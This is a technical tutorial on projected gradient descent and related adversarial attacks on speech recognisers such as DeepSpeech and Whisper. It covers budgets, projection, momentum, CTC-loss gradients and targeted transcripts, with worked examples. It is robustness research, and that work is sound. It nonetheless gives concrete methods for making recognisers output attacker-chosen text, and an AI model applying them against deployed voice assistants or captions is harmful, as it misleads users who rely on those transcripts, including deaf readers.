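# Projected gradient descent attacks on automatic speech recognition: recognition-loss and feature-space objectives

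## What is being attacked, and what counts as success?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into written text. Most current recognisers are neural networks, and someone who knows a network's internals can compute a small change to the input that produces a large change in the output. Researchers first documented this weakness of neural networks in image classifiers. In speech recognition, the change is faint noise added to a recording, and the resulting transcript contains wrong words or words that somebody chose beforehand. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard procedure for computing such a change. It takes many small steps, each in a direction that raises or lowers some score, and after every step it brings the accumulated change back within a fixed size limit. The person running it chooses the score, which can be, for example, the loss on the output text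 (the quantity that training minimised) or a distance between vectors that the network computes before it produces the text.

Transcription errors matter because other software uses the transcripts. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) lists voice assistants, live captions, meeting transcription and automatic note-taking among the applications that rely on ASR, and in its tests the errors carried through to the output of assistants and note-taking tools. Deaf people who read captions may have no other source to check them against. Attacks also matter to anyone who measures robustness, because an optimised perturbation comes closer to the worst case within a stated limit than random noise, which shows how a recogniser behaves on average.

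### From samples to features

A digital recording is a list of numbers. A converter measures the air pressure at the microphone at regular intervals and rounds each measurement, called a sample, to an integer. Microphone speech often has 16,000 samples a second, each stored in 16 bits, according to *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, a chapter of a standard textbook. A 16-bit integer runs from −32,768 to 32,767, and software commonly divides by 32,768 so that every sample lies between −1 and 1. This scaled list is the waveform, x, and a five-second clip at this rate has 80,000 samples. An attack adds a second list of the same length, the perturbation δ, and submits x + δ. A change of 0.001 in one scaled sample equals about 33 integer steps.

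Many recognisers work on a spectrogram, a table of how strong each frequency is at each moment, rather than directly on the samples. Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, uses a window of 25 milliseconds, moved forward 10 milliseconds at a time (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). A discrete Fourier transform splits each window into its frequencies. A bank of filters then adds up neighbouring frequencies in bands spaced along the mel scale, which approximates human pitch perception through the formula m = 1127 ln(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. Frequencies up to 1,000 Hz make up an eighth of the range that a recording sampled at 16,000 Hz can hold, but about a third of that range on the mel scale. Taking the logarithm of each band's energy gives the log-mel spectrogram. Older systems then apply an inverse Fourier transform to the log values to obtain mel-frequency cepstral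 coefficients (MFCCs), a more compact description of the same window (*Speech Signal Analysis*, lecture slides).

Every one of these steps has a derivative. The Fourier transform multiplies samples by fixed sines and cosines and adds the products, so its output is linear in the samples. Squaring, weighted sums and logarithms of positive numbers are elementary. The network that follows is differentiable because its designers could not have trained it otherwise. If s stands for the features, p for the probabilities that the network assigns to pieces of text, and L for any differentiable score computed from p, the chain rule joins the pieces:

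∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂p · ∂p/∂s · ∂s/∂x

Training uses the same method to find the derivative of L with respect to the network's weights, which it then changes, but an attack keeps the weights fixed and takes the derivative with respect to the audio. For the five-second clip, this gives 80,000 numbers, one per sample, each the rate at which L changes as that sample increases. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) computed this gradient for the recogniser DeepSpeech, including through the MFCC step, which earlier work had found hard to optimise through. They also adjusted the whole recording at once, whereas the earlier work on hidden voice commands had built its audio one frame at a time.

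Unlike the steps before it, the recogniser's final step has no useful gradient, because picking the most probable letter or word jumps from one option to another. The attack therefore changes the probabilities, and one must then run the recogniser to check whether the words changed.

### Three families of recogniser

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that maps audio to text. Its first part, the encoder, turns the spectrogram or the raw waveform into a sequence of feature vectors. Whisper's encoder receives 3,000 spectrogram frames for 30 seconds of audio, halves their number with a convolutional layer, and outputs 1,500 vectors, each 1,280 numbers long according to Jurafsky and Martin. HuBERT, a close relative of the wav2vec 2.0 model discussed below, takes the raw waveform instead. Its seven convolutional layers shorten the sequence of samples 320-fold, to one vector every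 20 milliseconds. The families of end-to-end models differ mainly in how they turn these vectors into text.

CTC models have the simplest way of turning encoder vectors into text. CTC (connectionist temporal classification) is a training loss that adds up the probability of every frame-by-frame spelling of the right text. For each encoder vector, a small output layer gives a probability to every letter and to a special blank symbol. A fixed rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. Without a blank between the two n's in "dinner", for example, the rule would merge them and return "diner". Given the audio, the choice at one frame does not affect the choice at the next, so, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, a CTC model does not implicitly learn which words tend to follow which. DeepSpeech, which Carlini and Wagner attacked in Mozilla's implementation, is a recurrent CTC network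 that reads 50 MFCC frames a second. wav2vec 2.0 usually uses CTC too. It first learns from untranscribed recordings by filling in masked stretches, then is trained with CTC on a smaller transcribed set.

In an encoder-decoder model, a second network, the decoder, writes the transcript one token (a letter, a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the tokens it has already written and, through cross-attention, all the encoder's vectors. Listen, Attend and Spell was an early model of this kind. Whisper is the best-known current one, and its second version was trained on 680,000 hours of speech.

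The third family replaces the purpose-built decoder with a large language model (LLM), a network already trained on large amounts of text. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular way to build such a system. Engineers take a separately trained speech encoder, add a trainable "projector" that converts its vectors into a form the LLM accepts, and fit the LLM with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Some systems are hard to place in either this family or the second. Meta's Omnilingual ASR comes in two versions, one with a CTC layer and one with a Transformer decoder, both built on the same wav2vec 2.0 encoder. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) labels the second version "LLM-ASR" because LLMs commonly use the same decoder module. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) accordingly lists it among systems with a pretrained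 LLM decoder, while Liu and colleagues put it with the encoder-decoder models. The label makes little difference to an attacker who wants gradients, because they can be computed from the text probabilities back to the audio samples either way.

All three appear to be in wide use in 2026, judging by published models. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng et al., 2025) maintains a public ranking, which covered 74 open models and 12 closed ones on 27 March 2026. The open models included 32 with Transformer decoders, 26 with CTC decoders, 12 with LLMs and 8 transducers, with some hybrids counted twice. Transducers add a small network to a CTC-like encoder to keep track of the text so far. About a third of the entries had an encoder derived from Whisper's. These figures count models, not users, and a single recogniser built into a popular phone could have more users than all the listed models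 combined.

In March, models in the LLM family led on accuracy. They made up six of the eight open models in the top ten for short English recordings, and the best CTC model came 34th. But by 4 September 2026 a CTC model from IBM was the fastest on the leaderboard, and Kingsbury and colleagues report that a companion model trained on more data was only 0.7% behind the most accurate entry, which included an LLM. A 2018 attack on DeepSpeech therefore targets an old model, but one of a type that is still competitive.

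### What the attacker wants and knows

An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but makes the model produce a wrong output. Here it is x + δ, where x is the original audio and δ is a perturbation whose size, under some stated measure, is at most ε. The attack is targeted if the attacker has picked the transcript in advance, and untargeted if any wrong transcript counts as success.

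Carlini and Wagner saw little value in untargeted attacks, since making a recogniser write "sentense" for "sentence" does little to help an adversary. This objection is fair up to a point, and it reflects a difference from image classification. An image classifier that labels a dog "cat" has failed completely, whereas a transcript can be wrong by one letter or wrong throughout. Untargeted attacks on speech therefore need a graded score. With one, they are useful for measuring robustness because they show how inaccurate the transcript becomes at a given perturbation budget.

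The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the aim. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. The attacks described here require only enough knowledge to compute gradients through the model, namely its architecture and weights. NIST acknowledges that the white-box assumption is strong, but says the main reason for making it is to test a system against the worst-case adversary and evaluate proposed defences. The assumption is plausible for openly published recognisers because anyone can download their weights.

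An attacker who doesn't have access to the model's weights can compute the perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate, and try it on the real one. The perturbation transfers if it works on both. Carlini and Wagner's setting was white-box, and they passed the altered samples directly to the recogniser, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between. Results from that setting on their own are weak evidence about attacks played through the air.

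### Scoring a transcript

Word error rate (WER) is the usual score. One aligns the recogniser's output with a reference text so that the fewest possible edits turn one into the other, counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = 100% × (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the speaker said "the train to leeds leaves at nine" and the recogniser returned "so the rain to leeds leaves nine". It inserted "so", substituted "rain" for "train" and deleted "at". Three errors over seven spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 42.9%.

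For a seven-word reference, an empty transcript has seven deletions and so scores exactly 100%. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed N, the number of words in the reference, so any score above 100% must involve insertions, which have no upper limit. Liu and colleagues report a WER of 1.18, or 118%, for their untargeted attack, which places a short sound before the speech rather than spreading noise over it. The recognisers must therefore have output some words that had no counterpart in the reference. A transcript with all seven correct words and eight spurious ones scores 114%, which is worse than the empty transcript.

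This lopsidedness also affects average WER. For ten recordings of seven words each, an attack that makes all ten transcripts blank has a mean WER of 100%. An attack that leaves nine transcripts perfect and turns the tenth into 70 wrong words has the same mean.

The WER of a targeted attack can be measured against either the true text or the target text. A high WER against the true text means that the attack did damage, while a low WER against the target text means that it succeeded. Exact match is a third and stricter measure, which counts the attack as successful only if the output equals the target. In the table, the true text is again the sentence about Leeds, and the target is "the train to leeds is cancelled".

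| Transcript after the attack | WER against true text | WER against target | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| the train to leeds leaves at nine | 0% | 50% | no |
| so the rain to leeds leaves nine | 42.9% | 66.7% | no |
| (empty) | 100% | 100% | no |
| "leeds" repeated 14 times | 185.7% | 216.7% | no |
| the train to leeds is cancel | 42.9% | 16.7% | no |
| the train to leeds is cancelled | 42.9% | 0% | yes |

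The complete targeted success in the last row has the same WER against the true text as the harmless garble in the second, because WER gives every word equal weight and this target happens to share four words with the original. In the first row, the attack has had no effect, yet the WER against the target is already 50%. A target WER therefore means little without the untouched recording's WER against the same target.

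The same caution applies to the true text, because recognisers make mistakes even without an attack. The most accurate model on the March leaderboard had an average error rate of 5.42% on ordinary English test sets, so only the increase over a model's clean score should be attributed to the attack. Formatting differences can also inflate the error rate. Srivastav and colleagues strip punctuation and capitals, remove filler words and standardise numbers before they count errors. Without such a step, writing "9" for "nine" would count as an error and be credited to the attack.

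Exact match avoids most of this but ignores near misses. Carlini and Wagner used it in their test on 100 recordings, each paired with ten wrong target phrases, and counted a single misspelling or extra character as failure. Their attack succeeded on every pair. On a model that is harder to attack, an attack might get within a word of its target but no closer. Exact match would score it zero, the same as an attack that had no effect, while the WER against the target would show the difference.

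## How does projected gradient descent find a perturbation in raw audio?

An attack on a recogniser is a search for the perturbation δ, within the budget ε, that makes some score as high or as low as possible. For an untargeted attack on a recording with true transcript y, using the recognition loss L (the loss on the output text) as the score, the problem is:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

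Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, by whichever measure the attacker has chosen. A five-second clip has 80,000 values, too many to choose by trial and error, so the attacker follows the gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD central to robustness research in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They defined a robust model as one whose loss stays low even under the worst permitted perturbation, and used PGD to search for that perturbation. Their experiments were on images, but the procedure works on any input with a usable gradient.

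### The loop

The attacker first picks a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps K. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Set δ to zero, or draw each of its values at random between −ε and ε.
2. Run the recogniser on x + δ and compute the loss against the chosen text.
3. Work backwards through the network to get g, the derivative of that loss with respect to each audio sample.
4. Move every value in δ by α, up or down depending on the sign of its derivative.
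5. If δ is now over budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that is within budget. This is the projection, written Π.
6. Clip x + δ to the valid range from −1 to 1.
7. Go back to step 2 until K steps are complete, then transcribe the result to see whether the words changed.

An untargeted attack adds the step, because it should raise the loss on the true text y. A targeted attack subtracts it, because it should lower the loss on the chosen text t:

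untargeted: δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)))

targeted: δ ← Π(δ − α · sign(∇L(x + δ, t)))

The sign of the gradient step is easy to get wrong. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, describe steps that minimise the loss on a target phrase, but their printed equations add the gradient, which would increase the loss. Published versions of PGD also differ in where the search starts. In *aaeCAPTCHA*, Hossen and Hei (2022) start from a perturbation of zero to make audio puzzles that speech recognisers would fail. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, a 2025 work on image inputs, describes a random start as typical. A random start lets the attacker repeat the search from different places and keep the best result.

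Step 4 uses only the sign of each derivative, not its size. Over a short distance, the loss changes by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all samples i. If no sample may move by more than α, the largest possible value of that sum is α times the sum of the |gᵢ|, reached by moving every sample by α in the direction given by the sign of gᵢ. Tiny changes can therefore add up. With 80,000 samples, an average |gᵢ| of 0.1 and a step of 0.001, the linear estimate of the change in loss is 8. Mądry and colleagues give a more practical reason, that using signs makes the step size easier to choose. The raw gradient can be large for one recording and tiny for another, whereas a sign step always has the same size.

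### Projecting back into the budget

The most common budget limits the largest change to any one sample, written ‖δ‖∞, to ε. The projection works on each sample separately, setting changes above ε to ε and changes below −ε to −ε, and leaving the rest as they are.

For example, an untargeted attack on a recording of only two samples might have ε = 0.002, α = 0.001 and a current perturbation of (0.0015, −0.0018). If the signs of the gradient are (+, −), the next step gives (0.0025, −0.0028), which is clipped to (0.002, −0.002), so both samples are at the limit. If the next gradient has signs (−, −), the step gives (0.001, −0.003), which is clipped to (0.001, −0.002). The first sample is now back within the limit, and the second is still at it.

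The other common budget limits the total energy through ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared values. Clipping samples one by one would not give the nearest permitted point for this measure. One shrinks the whole perturbation instead, using a formula that *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) gives for attacks on noise-removal models:

Π(δ) = δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

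After the step to (0.0025, −0.0028), ‖δ‖₂ is about 0.00375. Projecting onto an energy budget of 0.002 would multiply both values by 0.533, giving (0.00133, −0.00149). Unlike clipping, this rescaling preserves the proportions between samples. An energy limit also allows large changes to a few samples if the others barely change.

The same ε allows perturbations of very different sizes under the two measures. If no sample changes by more than ε, then ‖δ‖₂ can be at most ε√n for a recording of n samples. For the five-second clip, a largest-change budget of 0.005 therefore allows a ‖δ‖₂ of up to 1.41, which is close to an energy budget of 1.5 even though the two values of ε differ by a factor of 300. Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022), in *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, ran PGD with both limits on DeepSpeech 2, a CTC model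 whose WER was 11.0% without an attack. A largest-change budget of 0.005 raised the WER to 96.3%, and an energy budget of 1.5 raised it to 87.9%.

A fixed energy budget also becomes stricter per sample as the recording gets longer. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) avoid this by fixing the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and deriving a separate ε for each recording. The SNR in decibels is 20·log10(‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂). For a recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, limiting the change in each sample to 0.0016 keeps the SNR at about 30 decibels or higher.

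The last step clips the perturbed audio to the valid range, which rarely matters for quiet recordings. If a sample is at 0.999 and its perturbation is 0.002, the sum is 1.001, and clipping it to 1 leaves a change of 0.001. Clipping can only make a change smaller, so it never breaks the budget. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) makes the range an explicit constraint on audio attacks.

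### Why one step is rarely enough

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is older and simpler than PGD. It computes the gradient once, at the original recording, and spends the whole budget on it:

δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

FGSM is a single PGD step of size ε, starting from zero perturbation. It works well if the loss is nearly linear over the whole perturbation budget, and it can greatly reduce the accuracy of undefended image models. It cut the accuracy of one digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way from 99.2% to 6.4%.

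One gradient step is enough to damage a transcript, but repeated steps damage it much more. Hossen and Hei compared FGSM and PGD on DeepSpeech with 500 short recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. They measured audio in 16-bit integers, so their budgets of 250 to 400 correspond to about 0.008 to 0.012 on the scale from −1 to 1. FGSM produced a WER of 56% at the smallest budget and 68% at the largest. PGD averaged about 112% at every budget, with slightly less noise. At the smallest budget, its mean SNR was 17.5 decibels, compared with 17.0 for FGSM. FGSM changes nearly every audio sample by the maximum allowed, whereas PGD can reverse a change that later gradients show to be unhelpful.

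Targeted attacks need more than one step because the loss can stop falling along the fast-gradient direction before the system transcribes the target phrase. Carlini and Wagner plotted the CTC loss on the target phrase along two straight lines from an original recording. One line led to an adversarial example they had already found by a long optimisation, and the other followed the fast-gradient direction for the same distance. Close to the recording, the loss fell faster along the fast-gradient direction, but it then levelled off. Along the other line, it kept falling until it passed below 10, the level at which the system transcribed the phrase correctly.

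The gradient at the starting point was therefore accurate only near that point. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the non-linear computation of the MFCC features and the many rounds of recurrent layers, which cause the slope of the loss to change as the audio changes. A better direction existed, but the attacker could find it only by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. FGSM still produced untargeted errors in their tests. This is expected, because moving the audio in a roughly harmful direction will usually reach one of the many wrong transcripts, whereas a targeted attack must produce every character of a chosen sentence in the right order.

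The results of Żelasko and colleagues appear to fit this explanation. They gave both FGSM and a seven-step PGD a random phrase as the target. With a maximum change of 0.01, the WER of DeepSpeech 2 against the true text rose to 78% with FGSM and 98% with PGD, but the WER against the target stayed close to 100% for both. A longer attack, with up to 125 iterations on this model, brought the target WER down to 5%. They expected that more PGD steps would also have helped. However, if their code added the gradient as the printed equations do, the short attacks were moving away from the target phrase, so their failure to reach it would not show whether more steps would help.

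### How far the steps can reach

The step size α and step count K should be chosen relative to ε. If the perturbation starts at zero, a sample must move by ε to reach the edge of the budget, so K·α must be at least ε. A random start can place a sample at one edge, and it must then move by 2ε to reach the other. Making K·α somewhat larger is useful because samples change direction along the way.

A step can also be too large. If α is 2ε or more, each update moves every sample with a non-zero derivative to an edge of its allowed range, whatever its previous value, so the search can no longer make small corrections. Smaller steps follow the curve of the loss better, but the attack needs more of them, and each requires a forward and a backward pass through the recogniser.

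Published PGD attacks use different step counts and step sizes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a 2026 study of PGD on images, used 20 steps of ε/4 and found that the loss levelled off before the last step. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried three step sizes against Whisper-small and chose 50 steps of ε/25. The last column of the table gives the step count multiplied by the step size.

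| Work | Input | Steps | Step size | Total movement available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | images of digits | 40 | 0.03ε | 1.3ε |
| Mądry and colleagues | small colour photographs | 7 or 20 | 0.25ε | 1.75ε or 5ε |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | images | 20 | 0.25ε | 5ε |
| Żelasko and colleagues | speech | 7 | 0.2ε | 1.4ε |
| Hossen and Hei | speech | 50 | 0.11ε | 5.7ε |
| Liao and colleagues | speech | 50 | 0.04ε | 2ε |

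In the seven-step speech attack, a sample needs five steps in the same direction to reach the edge of the allowed range, which leaves only two for any correction. Żelasko and colleagues call it a weak PGD attack. On their other recogniser, an encoder-decoder model called Espresso, PGD oddly did less damage than the single step of FGSM, with a WER of 23% against 65% at a budget of 0.01. The seven steps optimised the loss on a random phrase, and progress on that loss need not mean progress on the loss for the true text. Training also played a part. When Espresso was retrained without label smoothing, which softens the training targets so that the model becomes less confident, PGD again did more damage than FGSM, with a WER of 59% against 22%.

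Hossen and Hei's search over settings gives a better idea of when additional steps stop helping. They tried nine step counts from 20 to 100 and nine step sizes, 81 combinations for each budget. Even the smallest combination allowed enough total movement to cover the largest budget once. Every combination caused at least one error in every recording. More or larger steps usually raised the WER until it levelled off, but they kept adding to the total distortion after that.

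The loss can level off below its maximum, so attackers restart from several random points. On a digit classifier trained to resist PGD, Mądry and colleagues measured accuracies of 93.2% after 40 steps and 91.8% after 100 steps from one start, and 89.3% after 100 steps with 20 starts. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations but very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would find much better perturbations than PGD. The evidence comes from small image classifiers, and the same may not hold for speech recognisers, given the curvature that Carlini and Wagner found in DeepSpeech.

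### Momentum

Plain PGD forgets the previous gradient as soon as it takes a step. If the sign of a sample's derivative flips from one step to the next, the sample goes back and forth and makes little progress. Momentum reduces this by stepping along a running total of gradients. In the usual version, called MI-FGSM despite having many steps, each new gradient is first divided by the sum of its absolute values, so that no single step dominates:

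m ← μ · m + g / ‖g‖₁

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(m))

The decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients keep. The method reduces to plain PGD when μ = 0 and weights all past gradients equally when μ = 1. VMI-FGSM also corrects each gradient using gradients taken at nearby points.

Liao and colleagues compared these methods on undefended Whisper-small. PGD and MI-FGSM both used ε = 0.02, the same step size and 50 steps, and MI-FGSM used a momentum decay of 1. PGD reached a WER of 61% and MI-FGSM 78%. VMI-FGSM, also with 50 steps, reached 79%. The higher WER came with lower audio quality on two of three automatic measures. On one of them, NISQA, clean speech scored 3.71, PGD 3.09 and MI-FGSM 2.52. This is probably because momentum keeps samples moving in the same direction, so more of them end up at the edge of the budget. The largest change is then the same but the total energy is higher, so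 some of the extra damage may come from the additional noise rather than a better direction. A comparison at equal SNR would separate the two effects.

Variants of PGD also differ in how they set the step size. *DeepProv* (2025), a paper on repairing neural networks, describes a momentum attack with step size α = ε/K, where K is the number of steps. If the perturbation starts at zero, its value at a given audio sample reaches the limit ε only if all K steps move it in the same direction. The paper also describes Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size during the run, so the attacker doesn't have to choose one in advance.

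### Most damage, or the smallest change that works

All of these variants fix the size of the perturbation and ask how much damage it can do. Carlini and Wagner's attack turns the question round: it fixes the result, a chosen transcript, and looks for the quietest perturbation that achieves it. They could not simply require the output to equal the target, because the final choice of words has no useful gradient. They therefore put the size of the perturbation and the loss into one quantity and minimised the sum:

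minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · L(x + δ, t) subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

A larger c gives more weight to reaching the target relative to keeping the perturbation small. The constraint limits dBₓ(δ), the level in decibels of the largest value in δ relative to the largest value in x, so a τ of −20 means that no change may exceed a tenth of the recording's peak. Carlini and Wagner kept the squared penalty alongside this limit because minimising the peak directly tends to make the optimisation oscillate without settling.

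The search begins with a loose limit, τ. Whenever it finds a perturbation that produces the target, it lowers τ and continues from there until it can no longer find one. It runs for up to 5,000 iterations of Adam, a standard optimiser that sets each sample's step from running averages of its past gradients and their squares. This takes far more computation than a fixed-budget attack. Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour for one example on a single NVIDIA 1080Ti graphics card, or a few minutes each when they processed ten together. Hossen and Hei made 500 examples in under four minutes with 50-step PGD on a newer machine with four graphics cards.

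Shorter versions of the scheme are common, and their results can be much weaker. Mehlman and colleagues ran it for 400 iterations on DeepSpeech 2 with an initial limit of 0.01, and the transcripts still had a WER of 67% against the target. Carlini and Wagner had reached the exact target every time. The models and recordings were different, so the shorter run may not explain the whole gap, but a failure after 400 iterations doesn't prove that the target was unreachable.

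An attack's name does not reliably show which problem it solves. Carlini and Wagner's speech scheme is a form of projected gradient descent if one enforces its limit by clipping δ after every Adam step. In their image experiments, Mądry and colleagues used "CW" only for a loss function borrowed from Carlini and Wagner, which they minimised with ordinary fixed-budget PGD. The survey of voice authentication states the attacker's goal as the smallest perturbation that changes the output, and lists FGSM and PGD as ways to achieve it, although both keep ε fixed. Descriptions of Carlini and Wagner's speech scheme also vary. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) describes it as having a penalty and a fixed limit on the largest change, whereas Olivier and Raj describe it as having no limit and adjusting the weight of the penalty until it finds the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

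The two problems need different measurements. A fixed-budget attack is measured by the error rate at each budget. On undefended DeepSpeech 2, for example, Mehlman and colleagues measured WERs of 57%, 76% and 88% at energy budgets of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The error rate is of little use when searching for the smallest successful change, because the search continues until the model outputs the requested transcript. Olivier and Raj therefore judge a model under Carlini and Wagner's attack by the SNR at which the attack succeeds. A model is harder to fool if the attack needs a louder perturbation, even if its final transcripts are just as wrong.

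## How does the CTC loss steer the transcript?

Every gradient step needs a score, whether the attacker fixes the budget or looks for the smallest change that works. For a CTC model, the natural choice is its training loss. Graves et al. (2006) introduced this loss in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* to handle a common problem in speech, where a recording comes with its text but nobody has marked where each letter occurs.

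### Adding up the alignments

An alignment, or path, picks one symbol (a letter, the space or the blank) for each frame, which is one vector of the encoder's output. The collapse rule turns the path into text by merging consecutive repeats and then deleting blanks. Carlini and Wagner give the example path a, a, b, blank, blank, b, which collapses to "abb". Deleting the blanks first would put the b's next to each other, and merging would then leave "ab".

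Given the audio, the model treats the frames as independent, so the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. Many paths collapse to the same text, and the probability of the text is their sum:

P(text | audio) = Σ P(path | audio), over all paths that collapse to the text

L = −log P(text | audio)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if the text has probability 1, and it has no upper limit.

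Suppose a recording has two frames and the model can output only the letter "a" or the blank in each, so there are four possible paths. The probability of "a" is 0.4 in the first frame and 0.3 in the second, so the probability of the blank is 0.6 in the first and 0.7 in the second.

| Path | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | a |
| a, blank | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | a |
| blank, a | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | a |
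| blank, blank | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | (nothing) |

The text "a" therefore has a probability of 0.12 + 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.58, and its loss is 0.545.

A real recording has too many paths to list. Hannun (2017) calculates in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* that a text of 50 letters without double letters has about 10⁴⁰ paths over 100 frames. Dynamic programming avoids listing them by merging all paths that have reached the same point in the text at the same frame. The algorithm puts a blank before, between and after the letters, so a text of U letters has 2U + 1 places, and it keeps a running total of path probability for each place. At each new frame, a path may stay where it is, move to the next place, or skip the blank between two different letters. It may not skip the blank between two identical letters, because the letters would merge. The new total for a place is the sum of the previous frame's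 totals for all the places a path could have come from, multiplied by the probability of the place's symbol at the new frame.

In the example, the places are blank, a, blank. After the first frame, their totals are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. After the second, they are 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, (0.6 + 0.4) × 0.3 = 0.30, and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. A path that ends in either of the last two places has spelled out the whole text, so the text's probability is again 0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58. Hannun's example has 100 frames and 101 places, so it needs 100 × 101 = 10,100 such totals.

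### What the gradient does at each frame

A matching set of totals, computed from the last frame backwards, shows how much of P(text) comes from paths that pass through a given symbol at a given frame. Dividing by P(text) turns this into a share between 0 and 1. In *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves derives a short formula for the gradient with respect to z, the raw scores from which the output layer computes the probabilities:

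∂L/∂z(symbol, frame) = P(symbol at that frame) − share(symbol, frame)

In the first frame of the example, "a" has a probability of 0.40. Paths with "a" in that frame contribute 0.40 of the total of 0.58, a share of 0.69, so the gradient for "a" is 0.40 − 0.69 = −0.29. In the second frame, the share is 0.30/0.58 = 0.52 and the gradient is 0.30 − 0.52 = −0.22. The gradients for the blank have the same sizes but are positive. A targeted attack moves against the gradient, so it raises "a" and lowers the blank in both frames, and the attacker does not have to choose a frame for the letter. The effect is stronger in the first frame, where "a" was already more likely.

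If the scores could be changed directly, a single step of size 1 would raise the probability of "a" to 0.54 in the first frame and 0.40 in the second, and the loss would fall to 0.32. A real attack can change only the audio samples, so it uses the chain rule to compute the gradient with respect to them. Each sample affects many frames, so the resulting change is a compromise between what would be best for each frame.

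Untargeted attacks raise the loss on the true text. A letter that appears nowhere in that text has a share of zero, so its gradient equals its own probability. Raising the loss therefore favours the wrong letters to which the model already assigns the highest probabilities. When the model gives the true text a probability near one, each share almost equals the corresponding probability, so the gradient is close to zero. An untargeted attack on a clearly spoken recording starts in this situation, but PGD keeps moving because its steps have a fixed size.

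### A low loss does not guarantee the transcript

A decoder must choose one text as the transcript. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol at each frame and collapses the resulting path. In the two-frame example, that path is blank, blank, so the transcript is empty, with a probability of 0.42. The text "a" is more probable, at 0.58, because three less likely paths all collapse to it. Greedy decoding misses it because it finds the most probable single path and doesn't add up the probabilities of paths that give the same text.

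Lowering the loss may not change the transcript straight away. If "a" had a probability of 0.49 in both frames, the text "a" would have a probability of 0.74 and a loss of 0.30, but greedy decoding would still output nothing.

The usual alternative is beam search, which goes through the frames while keeping a limited number of promising beginnings of the text and adds up the probabilities of the paths that lead to each one. In this example, it would output "a". It can still miss the most probable text because it discards most beginnings along the way, and Graves's book reports no practical method that always finds that text.

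Many systems also use a separate language model, which estimates how likely a word sequence is. Hannun describes the usual combined score, which multiplies the CTC probability by the language model's probability and a length bonus, each raised to an adjustable power. According to its documentation page *CTC beam search decoder*, DeepSpeech uses beam search and can add an external language model. With a language model added, an attack that lowers only the CTC loss optimises only one part of the decoder's score. If the target is an odd sequence of words, the decoder may choose a more ordinary phrase, even though CTC gives that phrase a lower probability than the target.

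A CTC loss below 0.693 guarantees that a decoder that searches exhaustively and uses no language model will output the target, because the target's probability is then above one half and no other text can be more probable. Attacks often succeed at much higher losses. In Carlini and Wagner's plot, DeepSpeech produced the target once the loss fell below 10, which in natural logarithms corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Competing phrases were evidently even less likely. The loss value alone therefore can't reliably show whether an attack has succeeded, and the attacker has to check by running the decoder that the system will actually use.

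### How long a target can be

Each frame can contribute at most one character, so a transcript cannot have more characters than the audio has frames. Double letters need an extra frame for the blank between them. A text of U characters, with r places where a character repeats the one before it, needs at least U + r frames. (Hannun gives the extra as 2r − 1, which is right only for r = 1. The text "aaa" has r = 2 and needs five frames, two more than its length.)

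The target "the train to leeds is cancelled" has 31 characters including spaces, and two double letters, so it needs at least 33 frames, or 0.66 seconds of audio at DeepSpeech's 50 frames a second. Few people could say the sentence that fast, but an attack doesn't have to follow the pace of speech. HuBERT's encoder works at the same rate, so the same limit applies to CTC models built on it.

### The 2018 results on DeepSpeech

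Carlini and Wagner took the 100 recordings in their exact-match test from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. For each recording, they chose ten wrong targets at random from phrases short enough to be reachable. The attack that succeeded on every pair of recording and target used the CTC loss with the shrinking limit. Its mean distortion was −31 decibels, which means the largest value in the perturbation was 2.8% of the largest value in the recording. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval for the distortion was −15 to −45 decibels, or about 18% to 0.6% of the recording's peak.

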